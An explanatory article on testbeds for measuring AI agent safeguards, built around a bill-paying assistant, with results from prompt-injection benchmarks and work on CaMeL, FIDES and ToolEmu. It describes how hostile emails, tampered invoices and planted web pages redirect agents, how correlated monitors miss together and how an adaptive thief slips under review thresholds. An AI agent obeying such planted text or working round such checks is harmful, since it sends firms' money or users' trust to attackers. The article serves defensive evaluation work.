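# Choosing testbeds for evaluating AI agent safeguards: theoretical models, simulation, emulation and live deployment

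## Agents, safeguards and the four kinds of testbed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as email, a browser or a command line. Its errors can be harder to undo than a chatbot's. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that an operator can filter a harmful sentence but not an email the agent has already sent or a payment it has already made. Developers therefore use safeguards. A safeguard is anything added to an agent to prevent harmful actions: filters on what the agent reads, checks on each action it proposes, permission rules, human approval, or safety training of the model itself.

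Before relying on a safeguard, a developer has to measure how well it works. They do this in a testbed, which consists of the tools, data, users, attackers and scoring around the agent. A testbed can be a set of equations, a program that imitates a bank, an isolated machine running real software, or the real bank. Each leaves something out, which changes the measured result.

### An assistant that pays bills

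Suppose a small firm connects an assistant to its mailbox and bank account. The assistant reads new messages and pays any invoices that are due. The firm has added two safeguards. A text filter withholds any incoming message that seems to contain instructions for the assistant. A payment check compares each proposed payment with the firm's records and releases it or holds it for the bookkeeper.

Anyone can email the firm, including a thief. The thief's message may look like an invoice but contain text intended to make the assistant pay a different account. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, to redirect it. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest with a similar setup, participants knew which defenses protected a simulated email assistant and tried to make it call a tool by sending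 it messages.

Four rates describe how well the firm's arrangement works. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. It depends on how the test scores success, since one tester may count a transfer that the assistant only proposed, while another counts only money that left the account. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions or inputs that a safeguard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks or sends for review. These two rates are measured separately for each safeguard, over messages for the text filter and over payments for the payment check. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the safeguard on, which for this firm means the share of genuine bills it pays correctly.

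Suppose the firm receives 2,000 messages in a month, four of them hostile, and the filter has a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The filter stops three hostile messages and lets one through. It also withholds about 40 harmless ones, so the bookkeeper who reviews the withheld mail finds about one hostile message in every 14. In a testbed where half of the 2,000 messages are hostile, the same filter has the same miss and false alarm rates, but 97% of what it withholds is hostile, so the bookkeeper's job looks easy.

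Evaluators often express a safeguard's benefit as a difference. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, gives the formula ΔASR = ASR₀ − ASR_d, the attack success rate without the defense minus the rate with it. A defense can bring attack success close to zero by always refusing to act, so the survey recommends that evaluators also report lost performance on ordinary tasks, false stops and delay. However, 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued measure only safety.

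### Where the four kinds come from

Researchers were sorting testbeds into kinds before language models existed. *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks* (White, Lepreau and colleagues, 2002) described three options for network researchers. A simulator models the network in software, which gives control and repeatability but may be too abstract to capture low-level effects such as interrupt load on a busy machine. A live network is realistic, but the experimenter cannot repeat the conditions and often cannot observe what happens inside the routers. Emulation combines the two by running real applications and operating systems over a synthetic network whose delays and losses the experimenter sets.

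Security researchers have used similar categories. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (Lange, Kott and colleagues, 2017) summarises a 2013 survey by Davis and Magrath of cyber ranges, which are facilities for practising attack and defense. Davis and Magrath divided the ranges into simulations, emulations and "overlays", which run experiments on live production hardware. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) covers moving target defense, which keeps changing a system's configuration, such as its network addresses, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It uses four classes: analytical models, simulation, emulation and real testbeds. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) applies the same four classes to decoys and false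 information. Jin-Hee Cho is an author of both the 2019 and 2021 surveys, so their agreement is not independent support for the scheme.

According to the 2019 survey, analytical models cost the least. One that Cho and colleagues cite calculates the attacker's chance of success from the size of the network, how much of it the attacker scans, how vulnerable the machines are and how often the addresses change. Such models show only the effects written into them, and some graph-based ones become unmanageable for large networks. Simulation allows more detailed attacks and makes it easy to vary one parameter at a time, but it still omits whatever the researcher did not anticipate. Emulation gives more valid results, but many emulators run an entire network on one computer, and the shared hardware limits the scale. Real testbeds rank best for validity and worst for cost and scale, and most of the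 studies that used them covered small or medium-sized networks. These rankings are the surveyors' judgement, and their summary table does not quantify how much results differ between methods.

Cost and convenience seem to have strongly influenced which testbeds researchers chose. Zhu and colleagues cite two works for probability models, three for emulation, ten for real testbeds and more than forty for simulation. They suggest that probability models are rare because a complex system has too many design parameters to describe mathematically. This seems to conflict with the 2019 survey, which lists "ease of modeling" among the advantages of analytical models, but both can be true because a small model is easy to write even if it is hard to make one that represents a system faithfully.

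"Real testbed" covers two rather different things in this literature. Most of the examples in the 2019 survey are laboratory networks with their own switches or a private cloud. Zhu and colleagues also count decoy accounts on Twitter, which attracted actual spammers. For an agent this difference matters more than the one between physical and virtual machines, because a mail server answers in much the same way on either. Applied to agents, then, the four kinds are:

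- Theoretical model: a mathematical description of agent, safeguard and attacker from which an analyst derives results without running the system. For the bill-paying assistant this might be an equation that links the payment check's miss rate to the firm's expected losses.
- Simulation: a test in which code or a language model imitates the tools' responses and the real software does not run. When the assistant orders a payment, a short program answers that the payment succeeded.
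- Emulation: a test in which the real software runs on isolated machines with invented data and accounts. The assistant logs in to a working mail server and a working accounting package, both full of fictitious invoices.
- Live deployment: a test on real services, with test accounts or with real users.

### "Emulated" and "sandboxed" in the agent literature

Agent researchers use some of these words differently. Li and colleagues grade benchmarks by realism, from static logs through "LLM-emulated", "sandboxed" and "containerized" to "live". In "LLM-emulated" tests such as ToolEmu, a language model writes the replies that a mail program or a bank would give. No mail or banking software runs, so network researchers would call this simulation.

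"Sandbox" is a looser term. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) traces it to computer security, where it means running an untrusted program with restricted permissions behind an isolation boundary. People now also use it for simulators, attack ranges, evaluation software and pilot schemes run by regulators. In its original sense, the word describes what the program can reach, not how realistic its environment is. An isolated machine running a real mail server is a sandbox, and so is one running ten lines of code that print "payment sent". Li and colleagues classify 34 of their 40 benchmarks as "sandboxed", which they define as "real or structured tool APIs in isolated environments" (an API is the interface through which a program calls a tool). Readers therefore cannot tell from this classification alone whether a benchmark ran any real software.

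Labels for the same benchmark can also conflict. AgentDojo tests prompt injection in email, banking, travel and office tasks. Li and colleagues class it as containerized, their term for real tools running in isolation. *SpecOps* (2026), a paper on automated agent testing, instead lists it among benchmarks that run in "text-only or simulated sandboxes". Readers have to check the benchmark's tool code to know which description fits.

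### A testbed is a mixture

Part of the trouble is that one label has to cover several components. Nussbaum's *Testbeds in Computer Science* reproduces a grid by Gustedt, Jeannot and Quinson that classifies the application and its environment separately. Running a real application is an in-situ test if the environment is real and emulation if it is modelled. Running a modelled application is benchmarking if the environment is real and simulation if it is modelled.

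On the grid, an agent test with a real language model and imitated tools can be classified in two ways. It is an emulation if the model counts as the application, which makes the name "LLM-emulated" defensible, and a simulation if the mail program and the bank's software count as the application. Classifying by the tools is more informative when the subject is a safeguard, because real software has permission checks, error messages and confirmation steps that an imitation may lack.

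An agent test has at least six components, each of which can be real or not. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Component | Theoretical model | Simulation | Emulation | Live deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Described by parameters | Real | Real | Real |
| Safeguard | Described by its error rates | Usually real | Real | Real |
| Tools | Absent | Imitated by code or by a language model | Real software, isolated | Real services |
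| Data | Assumed distributions | Mostly invented | Invented | Real, or planted in test accounts |
| Users | Absent or assumed | Scripted | Scripted, or played by testers | Real customers, or testers |
| Attacker | A probability or an optimising player | Prepared attacks or recruited people | Prepared attacks or recruited people | Recruited people or actual criminals |

Testers can combine columns or work outside them. White and colleagues built their facility to join simulated, emulated and real Internet links in a single experiment. Replay, in which a tester feeds recorded production traffic to a new model or safeguard, fits none of the four columns well because the data and users were real, but the users cannot react to anything the new version does.

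Which components need to be real depends on the question. Singh and colleagues make this point about physical systems, where they treat fidelity as closeness to whatever matters for the claim. In the bill-paying example, the firm needs real email to find out how often the text filter withholds harmless mail, but it could replace the bank with a dummy. To find out whether the assistant pays twice when the bank is slow to confirm, the firm can use invented email but needs the bank's actual software.

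### Abstraction error

Abstraction error is the difference between a rate measured in a testbed and the same rate in deployment, caused by what the testbed leaves out or gets wrong:

error = rate in testbed − rate in deployment

If the payment check misses 5% of fraudulent payments in a simulation and 12% in use, the error is −7 percentage points, and the simulation made the check look better than it is.

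More trials do not reduce this error. If the true success rate is 10%, an estimate from 200 attack attempts has a standard error of about two percentage points from chance alone. Running 20,000 attempts reduces that to about 0.2 points, but it does not correct for invented invoices being tidier than real ones.

Each metric has its own abstraction error, so a single testbed can overstate one metric and understate another. Tidy invoices will probably make the test understate the text filter's false-alarm rate. If the tester also places each hostile message directly in front of the assistant, the same test overstates attack success.

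The two rates must also measure the same thing. Li and colleagues report that rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones covering similar risks. Those benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so the gap between their rates does not measure abstraction error. Evaluators could estimate that error more cleanly by keeping the agent, the safeguard and the attacks the same and changing only the testbed. Even then, they would usually be comparing one testbed with a more realistic one, because few operators know the true rate in deployment.

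### Four conditions for a successful attack

The thief gets paid only if four things happen. The hostile text reaches the assistant, the assistant attempts the payment, the payment check misses it, and the payment takes effect. By the chain rule of probability, the attack success rate is the product of four terms:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(attempt | reach) × P(miss | reach, attempt) × P(effect | reach, attempt, miss)

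The vertical bar means "given that". The firm's text filter affects the reach term, because the assistant never sees a message that the filter withholds. The payment check affects the miss term.

The conditions after the bar limit the miss term to payments that the assistant attempted after a hostile message had passed the filter. These may be harder to recognise than the made-up fraudulent payments a developer might use to measure the payment check's miss rate. The check may also share the assistant's weaknesses. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that a monitor built on the same model family as the agent, or fed the same corrupted information, may reproduce the agent's vulnerability. In that case, the check fails most often on the payments that the assistant has been tricked into attempting.

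The scoring of *LLMail-Inject* came close to this breakdown, because an attacker's email had to be retrieved by the assistant, evade the defenses and produce a correct tool call. Most benchmarks, however, mainly score attack success as a yes-or-no outcome, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). A "no" can then mean either that the safeguard worked or that the assistant was not capable enough to follow the attacker's instructions. Li and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, where attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. WASP's developers attributed much of the remaining protection to "security by incompetence", and a more capable model would remove that protection.

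Testbeds differ in which of the four terms they measure and which they take as given. In a theoretical model, all four are inputs. The analyst chooses their values or takes them from experiments, then uses the model to work out their consequences.

Simulation measures the attempt term, because a real language model reads the hostile text and responds to it. It also measures the miss term if the actual payment check is in place. Reach is usually assumed. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) lists typical test designs that guarantee the agent will retrieve the hostile text, and *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that starts after the text has been delivered, at the point of injection. Setting reach to one multiplies the attack success rate by the same factor with and without the payment check, which overstates the difference ΔASR but leaves the ratio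 of the two rates unchanged. The ratio is not preserved for the text filter, because the filter acts on reach. Effect is normally assumed too, since the programmer of an imitation bank decides what it accepts.

Emulation lets the tester measure most of the effect term. A real accounting package may reject a malformed account number or require a second confirmation. An outside bank's fraud controls are still missing unless the tester can install them. The tester can also measure part of the reach term by sending the hostile message through a working mail server and letting the assistant find it among other messages, although the mailbox and its contents are still invented.

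In live deployment all four terms take their real values, but the firm may be unable to measure them. With test accounts, the tester learns how often planted messages get past the mail provider's and the firm's spam filters, but a practised thief's messages may get past them at a different rate. Attacks on real users are genuine but rare, and nobody has labelled them. If the check misses a fraudulent payment and nobody disputes it, the payment stays in the firm's records as an ordinary bill.

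## Theoretical models of a safeguard

An analyst can use a theoretical model to derive statements about every possible run, for instance that no text in an incoming email can make an AI assistant forward the mailbox. The analyst can also calculate numbers, such as the share of attacks that get past two checks. Both kinds of result apply to the real system only as far as the model matches it.

### Separating instructions from data

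An ordinary agent puts the bookkeeper's request and incoming emails into the same context, so it may follow instructions in an email rather than the request. A filter makes this less likely. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead removes the route by which text in an email could direct the agent's actions.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, trace the design to two older ideas. One is the "dual LLM" pattern that the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text. The other is the capability, a label that travels with a piece of data and records where it came from and who may read it. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the invoices due this week, CaMeL works as follows:

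1. A planning model reads the request and none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the new messages, extracts the payee, amount and due date from each, and pays those that are due.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels their contents as coming from outside.
3. A quarantined model reads each message and fills in the fields that the program asks for. It has no tools.
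4. The interpreter passes the extracted values, with their labels, to the payment tool. Just before the call it runs a policy, a small function that looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and answers "allow" or "deny".

The thief's email reaches only the quarantined model. If the email contains an order to forward the mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model cannot add one. But the thief can still trick that model into returning the wrong account number, which is why CaMeL also needs the labels. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what the policy check should catch.

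Nikolaou and colleagues write one such policy as a logical formula:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The formula requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted data. Of the four conditions for a successful attack, the fixed program sets the attempt term to zero for attacks that need a new kind of action, and the policy sets the miss term to zero for payments whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted data.

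The policy is awkward for a firm that receives invoices by email, because the amount due is in the email. The assistant would have to find the amount in the firm's purchase orders or ask the bookkeeper. CaMeL allows for asking the bookkeeper, because it can either block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot reported.

### What the proof says

Researchers at Microsoft used similar ideas to obtain a mathematical result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents their system, FIDES, which gives every item of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or secret, or a list of permitted readers). Anything derived from several items takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another,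 only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

With labels alone, the bill-paying assistant would soon be unable to pay bills. Once it reads one outside email, its whole context is untrusted, and a rule that allows payments only from a trusted context blocks every later payment. FIDES avoids this by replacing the untrusted text with a variable name in its planning model's context. The planner can query a quarantined model about whether the hidden message is an invoice due this week, with the answer restricted to yes or no. A one-bit answer has almost no room for hidden instructions, so a policy can let the planner continue, although the thief may still manage to change a "no" to a "yes".

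The property that Costa and colleagues show their method can enforce is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the firm's data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that the assistant makes. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means "agree on everything public". If the same calls leave the same public data whatever the secrets were, then no call copied a secret into a public place. With the right labels, the assistant cannot paste the firm's bank balance into an email to a supplier. The proof does not require the language model to be good at resisting manipulation.

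The definition holds g fixed, so it does not cover what an outsider learns from the choice of calls. Suppose the assistant asks suppliers for more time whenever the balance falls below $10,000. A supplier who gets this request learns something about the balance, even if the email doesn't mention it. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after the agent has read something secret.

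CaMeL has no equivalent proof, and according to Nikolaou and colleagues its developers named the lack of formality as a limitation. *CaMeLoT* partly fills this gap. It converts the planning model's program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them. A model checker then searches every path for a violation before any tool runs. In this map, any loop can stop or continue after each round, so the map includes paths that the real program would never take. The checker may therefore reject safe plans, but this simplification does not hide violations. It is unusual for an analyst to know the direction of a testbed's error in this way.

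Theory can also give an upper limit on utility. Costa and colleagues separate tasks that one fixed sequence of calls can solve, whatever the data contain, from tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. About 56% of the tasks in AgentDojo's mock bank are the fixed kind, and FIDES should ideally complete all of these under the policies they used. In tests, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 56.2% with the reasoning model o1. These results match the prediction partly by luck, because the planner also completed some tasks that the checks should have stopped. Adding policy checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent reduced its completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5%.

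### What the proof assumes

Let A be the event that every assumption behind a guarantee holds during an attack attempt. For the attacks that the guarantee covers, P(success | A) is zero, so

P(success) = P(success | not A) × P(not A) ≤ P(not A)

If the firm's labels or policies are wrong for 3% of attempts, the attack success rate can be as high as 3%. The proof gives no value for P(not A), so the firm has to estimate it by examining its own records, rules and staff.

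Labels are the hardest part to check. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, and acknowledged that people may have shared it more widely. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but they chose the labels already knowing the attacks. A firm doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. Its supplier records may look trustworthy even though a clerk copied an account number into them from a fraudulent email.

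Policies can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues describe a strict rule that lets a consequential call run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. For the payment tool in their tests, they used a looser rule, which checks whether the call came from a trusted context but ignores the labels on its arguments. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo that they counted as a genuine injection. In the bill-paying example, however, the looser rule would release a payment to the thief's account if the decision to pay came from a trusted context. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from a security vendor, adds that an organisation with hundreds of tools tends to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent policies.

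The user also has to be careful. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and Tallam and Miller object that a phishing message can get hostile text into it. A bookkeeper could also let hostile text in by accident by pasting a supplier's email into the request. When a policy refers a payment to the bookkeeper, the protection depends on how carefully the bookkeeper checks it, and people who see many warnings start to approve them without reading.

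Finally, the proof assumes that information leaves the system only by the routes in the model. Tallam and Miller list timing, error behaviour and the number of times a step repeats as signals that could reveal a secret. These signals matter more to a firm protecting confidential data than to one worried mainly about theft of money.

### Corrupted data inside a required action

Most tests of prompt injection use attacks that give the agent a new task. A supplier could attack a bookkeeper's AI assistant more subtly, by sending a real invoice with a false claim that a new price list applies. The assistant then does what the bookkeeper asked, with the right tool and the right payee, but pays too much.

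*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of "task-tampering" attacks. It classes outside content as an injection if the content is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one case, the agent has to settle a refund dispute using the marketplace's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99.

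The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: office work, maintenance of a software project, and marketplace disputes. For each case, the researchers kept the task and the harmful outcome the same and varied the argument. The argument could be a plain request for the larger refund, a false policy, a threat, a claim that the system cannot process a smaller sum, a reinterpretation of the recorded figure, or a misstatement of the authorised total. This gave 1,433 attacked runs for each combination of model and safeguard, including one attack per case that combined several arguments. The table shows averages over five models.

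| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | Removes suspected injections from tool output | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks calls against a plan and a list of parameters | 7.0% | 88.9% |
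| Progent | Checks calls against policies written by a language model | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires supporting evidence for calls that change something | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Requires key arguments to come from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent made little difference, and the 95% interval for its effect includes zero. The harmful call uses a tool that the task needs, so a rule about which tools may run does not stop it. For the two models whose logs the researchers examined, Progent blocked 8 of 116 attacked calls and the full version of DRIFT blocked 3 of 57. In all 11 cases, a check on the arguments blocked the call.

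DRIFT's isolator depends on recognising an injection in the text. For attacks that simply demand an outcome, it cut the success rate from 15.0% to 2.4%. Attacks that misstate the current situation read like ordinary evidence, and their success rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

CaMeL's result shows that a guarantee about data flow can cover tampering if its policies restrict the right arguments. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote the policies for recipients, amounts and similar fields, and assigned the trust labels. With this setup, CaMeL completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. If attack success had fallen in proportion to completed tasks, it would have dropped from 17.0% to about 2.4%. This estimate is crude because an attack can succeed in a run that fails the task, but it suggests that much of the apparent protection came from CaMeL completing fewer tasks.

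The loss in utility depends on the model. CaMeL's utility ranged from 6.7% with DeepSeek V3.1 to 21.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance in AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, so the loss also depends heavily on the testbed.

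These guarantees are harder to extend to free text than to amounts and account numbers. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm lies in something the agent writes, such as a message or a resolution note. A label can record that a sentence comes from a vendor's document, but not whether the sentence is true. Costa and colleagues' guarantee for FIDES does not cover attacks that only change wording, such as an email that causes the assistant to produce an empty summary. Zhang and colleagues did not test FIDES. A stricter policy could require trusted text everywhere, but this would reduce utility further.

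The 17% success rate without a safeguard does not predict how often attacks would succeed in real use. The researchers paired each attack with a task that leads the agent to the targeted decision, which a real attacker cannot count on. But their attackers planted text only once and did not adapt it to the safeguard, whereas real attackers may adapt theirs.

### The case for proofs

Defenders of guarantees can accept all these results and still prefer a proof to a test, because a proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. No finite test can do that. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

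If a safeguard stops all of n independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, so a safeguard that stops all 300 attacks in a test could still have a miss rate of 1%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker can write different ones.

The tampering benchmark shows how much depends on how strict the policy is, but it does not refute the defenders' argument. Under a loose policy, the firm overpays its supplier even though the proof remains valid. A strict policy makes the firm safer but leaves the bookkeeper to pay most of the bills by hand.

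### Two layers that miss together

The text filter and payment check from the bill-paying example have only miss rates, not proofs that they stop attacks. Multiplying these rates gives the share of attacks that both layers miss only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if each layer misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1%.

To derive the general case, let X₁ equal 1 if the first layer would miss a given attack and 0 if it would catch it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second layer. Both have mean p and variance p(1 − p). The chance that both miss is the mean of X₁X₂, which equals the product of the two means plus the covariance. If the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is ρ, the covariance is ρp(1 − p), so

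P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10%, this gives 1% if the layers miss attacks independently (ρ = 0), 1.9% if ρ = 0.1, and 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% if ρ = 0.5. Dividing by p gives the second layer's miss rate on attacks that the first has missed, which is p + ρ(1 − p). For ρ = 0.5 that is 55%, although the second layer misses only 10% of all attacks.

Two layers' misses are correlated whenever some attacks are harder for both to spot than others. Suppose that 18% of attacks are well disguised, that each layer independently misses 55% of these, and that both layers catch all other attacks. Each layer then misses about 10% of all attacks, and both miss the same attack about 5.4% of the time. This can happen even if the layers share no code or training data.

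To estimate ρ, the firm has to run both layers on the same attacks and record both verdicts. Its normal logs are not enough, because the attacks that the text filter stops never reach the payment check.

The DRIFT results suggest that correlation is not the cause of every weak second layer. Adding the plan and parameter checks to the isolator did not lower attack success, which was 6.6% before and 7.0% after. Progent, which also checks calls but has no isolator in front of it, also blocked few tampered calls, so the simpler explanation is that such checks have a very high miss rate on this kind of attack. A developer who measured that rate on attacks that redirect the agent would have put the wrong p into the formula.

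### A thief who adapts

The formula also treats p and ρ as constants. If thieves discover that disguised messages get through and send only those, each layer in the example above misses 55% of attacks, and about 30% get past both. Game models account for this by letting each side choose its best response to the other.

In a simple version, the bookkeeper checks a random share c of payments by hand and always spots a fraudulent one. The thief gains G from a payment that nobody checks and loses F if caught, perhaps because the bank closes the account. The thief's expected gain is (1 − c)G − cF, which is zero when

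c = G / (G + F)

If G is $2,000 and F is $6,000, checking 25% of payments is enough to make the attack unprofitable. If F is $500, the bookkeeper has to check 80%. If the thief sends emails automatically and loses almost nothing when one fails, the required checking rate c approaches 100% and random checks no longer deter the attack. The required rate depends mostly on F, which the firm can hardly observe.

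The analyst must also decide what each side knows. In *LLMail-Inject*, the participants knew which defenses they faced. The attacker in the tampering benchmark knows generally how the environment works, but not the user's exact task or the internal records. In the payment game, the thief knows what share of payments the bookkeeper checks, but not which ones. If the thief learns that the bookkeeper checks only payments above $1,000, they can send a $990 invoice, and checking the calculated share of payments no longer offers any protection.

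## Simulated tools

The payment game assumes a value for the thief's chance of fooling the assistant. A tester can measure that chance by giving a real assistant an imitation mailbox and bank. A second language model can write the bank's replies, and it can imitate any other tool that somebody can describe, but it may contradict itself. A short program that keeps a balance and a list of payments is consistent but does only what its author thought of.

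### A language model plays the bank

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues pioneered model-played tools in 2023 with ToolEmu, which they presented at the ICLR conference the following year. It has four parts:

- The tool specification describes a tool in words: its purpose, the inputs it takes and the results it returns. Nobody has to program the tool itself.
- The emulator, which is GPT-4, reads the specification and the earlier calls, and writes a reply. If the assistant asks for the firm's balance, the emulator makes up a figure and should stick to it afterwards.
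- The adversarial emulator also reads the test case's notes on what the user left unclear and which actions would be risky. It then invents circumstances in which a careless agent is likely to do damage.
- The automatic evaluator is a language model that reads the record of the run and grades the agent's safety and helpfulness.

Li and colleagues count 36 toolkits with 311 tools, and 144 test cases. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which used ToolEmu to test whether agents are safer if they can quit a task, mentions toolkits for bank accounts, patient records, smart locks and traffic control. Few testers could get a real traffic-control system to experiment on. Li and colleagues estimate that the method takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox.

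ToolEmu's test cases concern accidents rather than attacks, so the user's instruction is harmless but incomplete. For example, the bookkeeper might ask the assistant to pay "the Miller invoice", and the adversarial emulator might put two Miller invoices in the mailbox. A safe agent asks which one the bookkeeper means. Most of the firm's requests in an ordinary month would not contain such a trap, so the failure rate in these tests overstates how often the assistant would go wrong in use.

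Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be valid real-world risks. A reported failure can be invalid because the emulator wrote something that no real tool would return, or because the evaluator misjudged a harmless action. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a "false positive rate", but that term usually means the share of harmless runs that are flagged, and 31.2% is the share of reported failures that are invalid. For example, if the evaluator catches every valid failure and flags 48 of 144 runs, 33 of them correctly, it has flagged 15 of the 111 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of 14%. If it flags 96 runs and the same share is valid, it has flagged 30 of 78 harmless runs, or 38%. The 68.8% figure also does not measure how many failures the evaluator missed.

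Invalid failures can make a safeguard look weaker than it is. In the first example, suppose a payment check prevents 22 of the 33 valid failures but has no effect on the 15 invalid ones. The evaluator reports 26 failures instead of 48, a reduction of 46%, although the check prevented two thirds of the valid failures.

Simulated tools create a further problem for prompt injection tests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) argues that hostile text may fool the model that simulates the tools as well as the agent, and that a particularly successful attack could also hijack the model that grades the run. If so, the grades are least reliable for the most persuasive attacks, which testers most need to count correctly.

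### One invented page among real ones

A tester can limit these problems by using the language model to generate only a small part of the environment. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which look up web pages before they answer a question. It sends a harmless question to Google Search, takes the top five results and adds one page written by GPT-4.1-mini. The page may contain a false medical claim, an advertisement posing as a review, or instructions to the agent. Another model then judges the agent's answer against a checklist for that case.

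The researchers ran 300 cases on 17 models. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could choose its own searches, to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini when given the results of one fixed search. The search method made a large difference even for the same model. GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers in 57.4% of runs when it worked inside a program that split the question up and searched repeatedly.

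Dong and colleagues checked how much these rates depend on the simulation. Without the invented page, only 0.81% of answers were unsafe on average, so the page caused nearly all of the failures. Two of the researchers and the automatic judge agreed on 190 of 200 answers. Five models that judged the same 500 answers rated between 45.0% and 47.4% of them unsafe. In one comparison, changing the model that wrote the page raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 66.6% to 71.0%. Changing the model that wrote the test cases had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 90.5% with OpenAI's o4-mini to 76.4% with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

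Filtering the test cases also raises the rates of unsafe answers. The researchers kept a case only if a baseline agent gave the unsafe answer with the invented page and a safe one without it. This removes impossible attacks, which can't show whether an agent is resistant, but it also removes possible attacks that happened not to fool the baseline. In a separate experiment with advertising cases, 135 of 300 raw cases passed the filter with either of two baseline agents. o4-mini gave unsafe answers 86.4% of the time on the 27 cases that fooled the stronger baseline, compared with 49.7% on the other 108.

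Dong and colleagues warn that their rates measure susceptibility in a controlled simulation and do not directly estimate how often deployed agents fail, mainly because the invented page always reaches the agent. They also found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results from real web searches (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. If such pages were spread independently, about one search in five would return at least one in its top five results. Multiplying that fifth by 90.5% would still be wrong, because an ordinary content farm publishes shallow articles around advertisements and does not promote one particular unsafe answer.

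In another experiment, they asked an agent built on Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search, using only real pages. Its answer changed in 46 cases (4.6%), often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. With an invented page, the same model gave unsafe answers in 85.5% of runs. The questions and scoring differ, so the gap between these rates does not measure the abstraction error, but a developer who used 85.5% as a forecast for real pages would be badly wrong.

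Other choices in the simulation lower the rate. The invented page comes last in the results and appears only in the agent's first search, so later searches give the agent a chance to correct itself. Putting the page first raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 90.5% to 94.6%. The researchers also did not ask for persuasive pages, which they found worked better. This choice affects their test of a safeguard, a filter that looked for unreliable pages. The filter roughly halved the unsafe answers, although it caught only 44.2% of the pages. The researchers read the filter's reasoning and found that it mostly caught poorly disguised pages, so it would probably miss more pages from a more careful attacker.

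### Tools written by hand

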